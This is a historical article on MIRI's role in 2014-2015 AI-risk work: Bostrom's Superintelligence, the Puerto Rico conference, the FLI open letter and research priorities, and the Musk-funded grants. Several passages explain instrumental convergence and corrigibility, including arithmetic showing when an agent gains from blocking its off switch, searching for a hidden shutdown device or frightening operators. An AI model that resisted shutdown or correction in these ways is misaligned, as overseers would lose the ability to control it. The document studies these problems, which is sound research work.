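# MIRI and the mainstreaming of AI risk in 2014 and 2015: Superintelligence, the Puerto Rico conference and the first safety grants

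## MIRI and the publication of Superintelligence, 2013 to 2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on making smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The core of that problem, which researchers now call AI alignment, is how to make a capable AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. Until 2014 only a few small organisations worked on it. In July of that year Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico. Later that year it gave out grants for AI safety research, funded mostly by Elon Musk. MIRI took part in these events and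 wrote about them on its blog.

### MIRI before the book

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It initially aimed to speed up AI development. MIRI later explained that the founders had assumed greater-than-human intelligence would bring greater-than-human morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called "Friendly AI", an early name for alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities, through an annual conference called the Singularity Summit and training in rational thinking.

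The institute then handed the training to a separate organisation, CFAR, and sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012. As part of the sale, it agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two brands. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. Researchers had warned the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name.

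In April 2013 MIRI (2013) decided to do less public outreach and concentrate on mathematics. It doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and it thought that FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge would do it better because they had the prestige of their universities. The choice of mathematics was partly tactical, since many academics reject the assumptions behind arguments about the future of AI, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without agreeing that it matters. MIRI's example was the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty that a system reasoning by formal proof has in verifying that a successor using the same axioms will reach only true conclusions. When MIRI posted a draft of another result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

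MIRI had only one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014. In March MIRI (2014) announced new team members, including Benja Fallenstein, who had attended four of its workshops. Fallenstein and Nate Soares started as research fellows in April. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it planned to leave outreach to FHI, CSER, FLI, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the writer James Barrat. MIRI described itself as the only place with full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. It also reported hearing that AI researchers had begun to ask what they and their students could do about the problem, and it planned to write a technical agenda to answer them.

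The same plan set a "stretch" goal of $1.7 million for the year. MIRI's review of 2014 gives the actual contributions as $1,237,557. The largest sources were:

- about $400,000 from a summer matching challenge, half of it from Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall
- about $200,000 from a winter matching challenge, half of it from the Thiel Foundation, the charity of the investor Peter Thiel
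- about $175,000 from SV Gives, a one-day fundraiser
- about $150,000 more from the Thiel Foundation
- about $105,000 from the programmer Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency Ripple.

The Thiel Foundation therefore gave about a fifth of the total. Contributions had been slightly higher in 2013, but only because McCaleb made a single gift of about $525,000.

### The argument of the book

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. His first premise is that machines could reach that level. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, lists the routes Bostrom considers, including AI, emulations of human brains and genetic enhancement. Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible route because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory and processing power. He also notes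 that a speed at least a million times that of the brain is physically possible.

How fast a machine would pass from human level to far beyond it is a separate matter. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as effort ("optimization power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"):

dI/dt = D / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, D is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is the difficulty of improving it further. D grows slowly while people do the work. Past a "crossover" point, the system does most of the work, so D rises with I. Growth is exponential if D is proportional to I and R stays constant, but it slows down if R rises quickly enough. Bostrom thought a transition lasting from minutes to a few years was more likely than one lasting decades, and he argued that a single project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to impose its goals on the world.

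Informed readers doubted this part of the book most, and Brundage collects three of their doubts. The economist Robin Hanson saw no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else because, he argued, intelligence consists of many separate skills and innovation is spread over the whole economy. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably brings faster progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that growing complexity might be a "wall" for both machines and humans. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that a rapid explosion deserved serious research but had not settled whether it would happen.

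The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent system could spend its existence counting the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is only about what is possible, and it does not imply that goals will be random or that engineers could easily give a system whichever goal they liked. But if the thesis is true, it is not safe to assume, as MIRI's founders once did, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be good.

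The third thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine built to calculate digits of pi has a reason to avoid being switched off or given another goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because either would stop it from calculating more digits. There are exceptions. For instance, an agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, or because its current goals take up too much storage.

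Together, these premises imply that designers would have to get the first superintelligence's goals right before they switched it on. People can normally repair a machine's faults after building it, but a superintelligent system with a faulty goal would have a reason to prevent the repair, and if it had already surpassed everyone else, it would also have the means. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong of how a reasonable instruction could go wrong, in which a system told to keep people "safe and happy" might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

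### Ernest Davis's objection and MIRI's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was one of the more substantial early critics. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised the book's first three chapters as the best survey of their subject he had seen, but attacked the steps in its argument that lead from intelligence to catastrophe. The review is dated 23 October 2014, and Davis published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the following year.

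Davis denied that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. He argued that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one does if its users wait. He also did not think ethics would be especially hard for a machine. A system able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and its builders could then tell it to do nothing that a chosen list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. As a last resort, they could put a hidden device in the machine, out of its reach, to cut the power on a signal.

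MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) appeared on 6 February 2015. On power, MIRI answered that saving time is the advantage at issue. At a million times human speed, a group of artificial scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. In a note, MIRI made a considerable concession to Davis, that thinking might not be the bottleneck. If a discovery needs a giant particle accelerator, somebody still has to build it, and people would have more time to watch and regulate.

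MIRI's reply on ethics was stronger. A person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, and a machine could likewise understand human morality without acting on it. To turn Davis's list of the dead into a working instruction, programmers would have to define "preference" and "disapprove" in code, or else trust the machine to define them honestly. MIRI addressed the power switch in only a clause, saying that shutdown buttons would work only together with a solution to the problem of making systems "corrigible". A corrigible system does not resist when people correct it, repurpose it or shut it down. MIRI had released a report on that problem in 2014 but did not explain to Davis why a hidden switch would fail.

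### The reading group and the Berkeley talk

MIRI began to promote the book before it reached American shops. On 25 July 2014 MIRI's *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014) announced a talk on 12 September and introduced Bostrom as a frequent collaborator of its researchers. The talk was the last public stop on the tour that the Future of Humanity Institute (2014) had scheduled. Bostrom was also due to speak in Boston at an event held by FLI and Harvard Effective Altruism, and to industry audiences at Microsoft's research lab and Google's headquarters. C-SPAN's BookTV recorded the Berkeley event, and in November MIRI (2014) pointed its readers to the video and transcript.

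On 31 August, the week of the American release, MIRI announced an online reading group for the book. Katja Grace ran it on the discussion forum LessWrong, posting every Monday from 15 September. The group covered the book in 29 sessions, about half a chapter at a time. In each post Grace summarised the week's reading, added notes and an opposing view, and suggested research projects.

The tenth session, on 17 November, dealt with instrumental convergence. Grace asked participants to distinguish goals that help almost any agent from goals that help in almost any situation. A warehouse full of corn would serve nearly any purpose, but only for a creature that eats corn and expects a disaster. She knew of no strong criticism of the thesis, so she made the case against it herself. She argued that a goal can be useful but still less worthwhile than other uses of effort, which is why adults rarely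 spend much time on raising their own intelligence. Nobody had estimated how strong or how general the supposed reasons for pursuing convergent goals were. Real systems would also be engineered, so even if most conceivable goals favoured ruthless acquisition, a system might be given a rough copy of human values that included a dislike of greed. She also asked whether participants could think of more convergent goals, and whether nearly all final goals would lead a system to try to expand beyond the cosmological horizon. One participant replied that some goals don't require the agent to survive and look after them, as with animals that release thousands of eggs into the ocean and leave them.

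MIRI also shared this news with its supporters through its newsletters. In *MIRI's September Newsletter*, executive director Luke Muehlhauser (2014) listed the reading group first among the updates, below a note that the summer matching challenge had closed on 15 August. The challenge, MIRI's largest fundraiser of the year, had therefore ended before the book's American release and tour.

### Replies to other critics

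In November 2014 the website Edge.org hosted a discussion of the risks of advanced AI, centred on *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. MIRI responded on 18 November with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). The physicist Lee Smolin had assumed that the concern about AI rested on Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power. MIRI replied that neither it nor Bostrom made that argument, and that both expected human-level AI later than the field's most-cited researchers did. In a recent survey, those researchers' median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

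The psychologist Steven Pinker had asked why an intelligent machine should want to depose its masters, and suggested that people were projecting male ambition onto it. MIRI replied that a machine would not need to be hostile to seize power, because taking over the world would serve almost any goal. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis, which says that certain intermediate goals are useful for many final goals and that many agents are likely to pursue them. Grace had posted her doubts about even Bostrom's weaker claim the day before.

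MIRI published its other two main replies after the end of the year, although its review counts them among its work for 2014. One was the answer to Davis, and the other was *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which came out on 8 January 2015. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that human-level AI was too distant to worry about, and the philosopher John Searle that a machine without consciousness has no real motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. MIRI replied to Brooks that nobody can be confident human-level AI is far off if nobody can predict when it will arrive. It answered Searle by quoting Stuart Russell, whose version of the argument avoids Searle's objection because it does not refer to consciousness. Russell had argued that if a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values,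 and one of those may be something that people care about.

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Most people heard of AI risk from celebrities, and MIRI attributed most of the 2014 publicity to "the efforts of others". People disagree about how much of it came from *Superintelligence*.

In early August 2014, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At an MIT event on 24 October, he compared building AI to summoning a demon.

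Stephen Hawking, by contrast, published his concerns three months before *Superintelligence* came out, in "Transcending complacency on superintelligent machines", an April 2014 article with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. MIRI wrote in its November reply to the Edge discussion that the comments of Musk and Hawking seemed "heavily informed" by *Superintelligence*. The book cannot have informed Hawking's article, though he and his co-authors may well have known Bostrom's earlier papers. Hawking's most famous warning, that full AI could end the human race, came in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014 and repeated a concern from the April article.

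Bill Gates spoke later than either, in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015. He said that he was concerned about superintelligence and agreed with Musk, which links him to the book indirectly, through Musk. In March he recommended Bostrom's book by name in a public conversation with Musk at the Boao Forum in China.

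## The Puerto Rico conference, the open letter and the research priorities, January 2015

In the first days of 2015, FLI brought more than 70 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The conference produced an open letter and a list of research priorities. The list includes several research problems that MIRI had written up to prepare for the conference.

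### The conference

The conference ran from the evening of Friday 2 January to lunchtime on Monday 5 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the funding and organisational support. The scientific committee had eleven members, none of them from MIRI. They included Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the three founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought a year earlier.

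FLI invited no journalists and applied the Chatham House rule, under which nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) described the event as genuinely secretive and said the organisers would not release a full list of attendees. FLI later put biographies of 77 participants on its website.

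The programme had four themes, each with a three-hour session:

- **Economics** (Saturday afternoon): how to gain from AI while limiting the damage to the labour market.
- **Human-level AI** (Sunday morning): whether, how and when it might come. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was one of the speakers.
- **Intelligence explosion** (Sunday afternoon): whether AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human level, and what people could do about it now.
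- **Law and ethics** (Monday morning): who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and what rules military systems need.

The organisers told the Sunday morning speakers to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics to the afternoon session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The afternoon speakers were Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panellists were Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One question for the session was whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's own term, was possible. The afternoon was devoted to MIRI's subject, but most of the programme covered other topics.

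The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes biographies of five people from MIRI: Luke Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Katja Grace and Benja Fallenstein. The caption to the group photograph lists all of them except Fallenstein. It also lists Michael Vassar, a former executive director of MIRI; János Kramár, an FLI organiser who had been a visiting fellow at MIRI in 2010; and Howie Lempel, who was looking into global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy.

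FLI published the slides of many talks, but there is no public record of the discussions, so outsiders cannot check the "rapidly-formed consensus" that Soares later recalled. The open letter does show what participants were willing to sign.

### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. The letter is short and optimistic. The signatories describe a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and that its effect on society will probably grow. They say the benefits could be huge and might even include an end to disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

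The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "risk", and the closest phrase in it is "potential pitfalls". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or regulate AI research, and the consensus they described was about progress rather than danger. Someone who thought human-level AI was centuries away could sign the letter without changing their mind.

This probably helped FLI get such a wide range of signatures. The presidents of two of the field's main bodies, Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, signed the letter, as did Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's founders. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, although none of the three is on the conference's participant list. Bengio was among those who had doubted that AI could improve itself explosively. Stephen Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak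 and all five MIRI people on the participant list also signed.

On the day of release, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000. By the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter 2015 issue, there were nearly 7,000, and the counter on FLI's website now shows 11,251. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. The later totals are therefore weak evidence of opinion within AI research, and the early names are better evidence.

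Many journalists read the letter as a warning about machines taking over. Selman told Popular Science that it was meant to calm such fears and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and a job for "a few people". He argued that computer scientists know many problems that a machine could solve in principle but not in practice, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so extra computing power may bring little extra ability. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was also alarmed that reporters wrote about almost nothing except superintelligence.

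The magazine soon had to add an update, because Musk had announced $10 million for research of the kind the letter called for and had spoken of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The writer conceded that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The signatories agreed on what to do next, but for quite different reasons. CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, took a position between Musk's and Selman's. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, but that researchers would need that time to prepare.

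### The research priorities document

A longer document attached to the letter gave examples of the research that the signatories wanted. The 23 January version, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divided these examples into short-term and long-term priorities. Dewey was a research fellow at FHI.

The short-term part covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The authors ask which jobs machines will take over first, whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced, and who should pay when a self-driving car kills someone. In computer science, they sort the ways in which a system can go wrong under four headings:

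- **Verification:** "Did I build the system right?" Engineers try to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** "Did I build the right system?" A system can meet its formal requirements and still do things that nobody wants.
- **Security:** how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" People need some way to step in after the system has started to operate.

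The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in the form that a proof about a system takes:

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world, and ψ for their requirements. A correct proof of this kind can still fail to protect anyone if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example of a wrong requirement is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. They cannot find this mistake mathematically, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

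The long-term part uses the same four headings for systems that could outperform people at most cognitive tasks. The paper does not predict that such systems will be built. It argues that the chance of success in the foreseeable future need only be "non-negligible" to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It also points out that confident denials have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, and in 1956 Britain's Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge".

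The insurance comparison is only partly convincing. An insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, but research done decades early may be about the wrong kind of machine. Justifying the spending also requires some reason to think that early work would help.

On the intelligence explosion, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" quoted a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel's members had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", although they wanted more research on how to understand and verify complex systems. The paper did not endorse the approaches of groups such as MIRI, but said that new work on the subject could "extend or critique" them.

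### MIRI's technical agenda

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the overview paper on 23 December, ten days before the conference. MIRI had promised the agenda, which consists of the overview and six supporting papers, in its mid-2014 plan. Soares wrote in June 2015 that MIRI had compiled the agenda "in preparation for the Puerto Rico conference". MIRI later retitled the overview *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

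Soares and Fallenstein's overview, originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divides the work into three parts: designing agents that reliably pursue the goals they have, making those agents tolerant of their designers' errors, and giving them good goals. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would explain why people could trust a system, not just a system that seemed to behave well in practice. Most of the problems they thought researchers could already work on were about reliability.

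Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite MIRI's work on all six of the agenda's topics, and only in the long-term part of their document:

| Topic | What researchers need to work out | Heading in the document | Work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verifying systems | How a system can trust a changed or improved version of itself | Verification | MIRI report on "Vingean reflection" |
| Decision theory | How to choose when other agents' choices are correlated with one's own | Validity | MIRI report on decision theory; a paper on the Prisoner's Dilemma with MIRI co-authors |
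| Embedded agents | How a system should reason about a world that contains the system itself | Validity | MIRI report on world-models |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely a mathematical statement is when nobody has yet proved or refuted it | Validity | MIRI report on logical uncertainty |
| Value learning | How a system can learn what people value if they cannot write it all down | Validity | MIRI report on value learning; the agenda overview |
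| Corrigibility | How to build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down | Control | Paper on corrigibility by MIRI staff and Stuart Armstrong of FHI |

Some of these topics address gaps in textbook models of rational agents. In a standard model, the agent sits outside its environment and exchanges signals with it, whereas a real computer is part of the world and other things in the world can alter it. Standard probability theory also gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, but a real system that has not had time to work out whether a very large number is prime needs to assign that claim a probability between 0 and 1.

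### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

The first topic in the table includes the "Löbian obstacle", which MIRI had used as an example of its mathematical work in 2013. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal theory that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". The theorem is:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

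The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if T already proves P.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, because the successor is smarter. It needs a general reason to trust it.
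2. It knows that the successor will take an action *a* only after proving in T that *a* is safe. In symbols, it knows that □Safe(*a*) will hold.
3. To conclude that *a* really is safe, it needs □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves Safe(*a*).

The agent would therefore have to be able to prove the safety of each action itself, so it would gain little from a smarter successor. The agent also can't use a version of T that proves its own soundness. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would also prove every P, including 0 = 1. The agent could reason in a stronger theory that proves T sound, but its successor would then have to use a weaker theory than the agent's, and each later generation would need a weaker one still.

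Löb's theorem is also useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma paper in the table, which is about programs that can read each other's code. Take two programs, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Given enough time to search for proofs, both cooperate, though it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. To see why, let C be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves C, then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. T can verify this reasoning, so T proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T then proves C.

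Russell and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could overcome the obstacle, and whether similar problems would arise with methods other than formal proof. The second question matters a good deal for MIRI's agenda because hardly any AI systems choose their actions by proving theorems. A system that trusts its successor based on evidence, as people trust each other, might not face the obstacle in this form.

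### The off switch

Simple arithmetic illustrates the problem of corrigibility. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of value if it keeps running and 0 if people switch it off. If they will press the switch with probability *p*, the agent's expected value is 10(1 − *p*). Blocking the switch secures the full 10, a gain of 10*p*. When *p* is one half, the gain is 5 units, so the agent has a reason to block the switch whenever doing so loses it less than 5 units.

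One fix is to give the agent 10 units for being off as well. It then has no reason to block the switch, but no reason to maintain it either. If the switch breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's reward by 1 unit, the agent does better to leave it broken. Raising the reward for being off to 12 gives the agent a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined more refined versions of this idea in the corrigibility paper and did not find one that met all their requirements.

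The arithmetic also fills a gap in MIRI's reply to Ernest Davis, who had proposed a hidden power switch. Hiding the switch works only as long as the agent gives no weight to the possibility that one exists, because any *p* above zero gives the agent some reason to look for it. Russell and his co-authors wrote that both theoretical and practical work on this topic appeared "tractable and useful".

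### How much of the document came from MIRI

The version of 23 January has 95 references, of which 11, or about 12%, are connected to MIRI. Six are MIRI technical reports: the overview and the reports on self-verification, decision theory, world-models, logical uncertainty and value learning. The other five, by MIRI staff or research associates, are the papers on corrigibility and the Prisoner's Dilemma and three works by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin. A commenter on LessWrong arrived at the same figures in 2015.

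The commenter then added eight works that broadly agreed with MIRI, including *Superintelligence*, to reach 19 of 95, or 20%. That share overstates MIRI's influence, because one of the eight is a 1965 essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an intelligence explosion 35 years before MIRI existed. MIRI's influence is clearer in the long-term part alone, which cites 39 different works. All 11 works by MIRI and its associates are among them, making up more than a quarter of the literature in that part.

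The citations are better evidence that Russell, a leading AI researcher and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought MIRI's questions worth listing next to those of established fields than they are of the quality of MIRI's research. They are not an independent verdict on that research. MIRI wrote the agenda papers for this conference, and Russell and his co-authors thank Muehlhauser for feedback on the document. They also thank Hibbard, who wrote three of the 11 works, and credit Kramár, the former visiting fellow, with major input. The MIRI reports were also brand new, so other researchers had had little time to test them. Russell and his co-authors kept all 11 works when they published the document in *AI Magazine* at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), and they added a paragraph rejecting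 the charge that their agenda was "anti-AI".

Muehlhauser (2015) told MIRI's supporters in *February 2015 Newsletter* that the open letter "cites several MIRI papers". The letter that thousands of people signed does not cite any papers, and the citations are all in the document attached to it. In June, Soares correctly referred to the attached document when he wrote that it cited MIRI's agenda "extensively". That is a fair description of the document's long-term part, but the short-term part does not cite MIRI.

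## The Musk-funded grants and MIRI's award, 2015

On 15 January 2015, four days after FLI released its open letter, Elon Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Siegel (2015) quoted Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed. CSER (2015) said that most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI used the gift to run an open competition, and MIRI was one of the winners.

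### The competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for proposals on 22 January. It planned to give out about $6 million in this first round, according to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would fund new research centres on AI policy.

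Applicants had to be working on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time. It also prioritized work on near-term problems that was likely to be an important first step. FLI wanted to fund research that would otherwise not happen, so it warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally not be a good candidate for US National Science Foundation (NSF) or corporate funding.

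For the first round of review, applicants submitted only a short summary, a draft budget and a CV, due on 1 March. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported on 30 March that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, and that FLI had invited roughly the strongest quarter to the second round. Full proposals, up to 15 pages for a project and 20 for a centre, were due on 17 May, and a panel met in late June to make the final choice. On 1 July Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, named 37 successful teams, about one in eight of all applicants and about half of those who reached the second round.

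### The second funder

Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed the competition closely because it was considering adding its own money. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with only $6 million, FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. At the panel meeting in June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest.

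FLI had to spend Musk's $6 million evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. A one-year project costing $100,000 would use that much of the first year's allowance and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years, so FLI could not spend the whole sum if it funded any short projects. The extra money from Open Philanthropy could also cover those projects, and Lempel helped rework the budgets of others so that they ran longer.

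Amodei also joined the review panel. He argued for 11 of the first-round proposals. FLI advanced 10 of them to the second round, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the 10 would not have advanced without his support.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel's decisions but critical of how FLI had dealt with applicants. The call for proposals had set an approximate minimum of $100,000, but FLI advised the finalists that proposals below that figure were more likely to succeed, and ten of the 32 project grants were below it. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw, and that this might partly explain why there was so little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Only one of the 37 grant titles mentions deep networks.

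### The published totals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published several totals for the programme, mostly because they measure different things. The $11 million in the headline of *$11M AI safety research program launched* covers the whole programme, including money that FLI was holding back for later. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists every award and gives $7.1 million as the amount awarded, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

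| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Musk's pledge |
| $11 million | Musk's pledge plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000, rounded |
| About $7 million, or $7.1 million | The money for the first round: $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 awards that FLI recommended |
| $6.5 million | FLI's later figure for what it awarded |

The 37 awards add up to $481,170 less than the money available for the round. FLI did not explain the difference, but the rule about spreading Musk's money evenly may account for part of it. The later figure of $6.5 million is about $200,000 lower still. FLI paid the longer grants in yearly instalments and made each new instalment depend on progress, so some teams may have received less than the list shows. In 2018 FLI gave out another $2 million of Musk's pledge in ten grants (Conn 2018, *$2 Million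 Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

The shares below use the sum of the listed awards, $6,704,830.

### What FLI funded

The winners covered most of the subjects in the research priorities document. Tom Dietterich received $200,000 to design learning systems that notice when they meet something their designers did not anticipate, and act cautiously or ask people for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received the same amount to work on robots that explain their decisions. Heather Roff ($136,918) studied what "meaningful human control" of weapons would require, and Michael Webb ($76,318) looked for the best tax and subsidy policies for an economy moving toward full automation. Bart Selman, who had told Popular Science that superintelligence was not much of a worry, received $24,950 to study what computational complexity implies for scaling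 up AI. Only two of the 37 titles contain the word "superintelligence", although several other teams also planned to study very advanced AI.

The largest award by far was $1.5 million, the most the call allowed and 22% of the total. It funded a research centre under Nick Bostrom, which the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described as a joint centre of FHI and CSER for policy and technical research. The university expected the grant to make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

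The two largest project grants went to Stuart Russell ($342,727) and Francesca Rossi ($275,000), who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Both were prominent AI researchers and strong candidates anyway, and FLI had promised confidential review by recognised experts. But their ties to FLI mean the list of winners is not a fully independent judgement of who was doing the best work.

### MIRI's share

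MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* announced that it had won $299,310. This was the sum of two awards, and MIRI also had a part in two others:

| Project | Amount | MIRI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein, "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests" | $250,000 over three years | Award to MIRI for its own research |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | $49,310 | Award to MIRI for AI Impacts |
| Ramana Kumar (Cambridge), self-reference in a theorem prover | $36,750 | Fallenstein collaborated, and MIRI administered the money |
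| Owain Evans (FHI), learning human preferences | $227,212 | Jessica Taylor, a new MIRI researcher, collaborated |

The $250,000 was 3.7% of the round, and the announced $299,310 was 4.5%. Including Kumar's award, MIRI administered $336,060, or 5%. Bostrom's centre received six times as much as Fallenstein's project, but only three of the 32 project grants were larger than Fallenstein's, and one was the same size.

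Bensinger (2015) wrote in *July 2015 Newsletter* that the $250,000 would pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work on MIRI's technical agenda. AI Impacts used its grant to research when advanced AI might arrive and what effects it might have. Grace was comparing the computing power of the brain and supercomputers, and looking for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to judge how likely one was in AI. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the money, together with $8,700 from FHI, would support a part-time researcher until September 2016.

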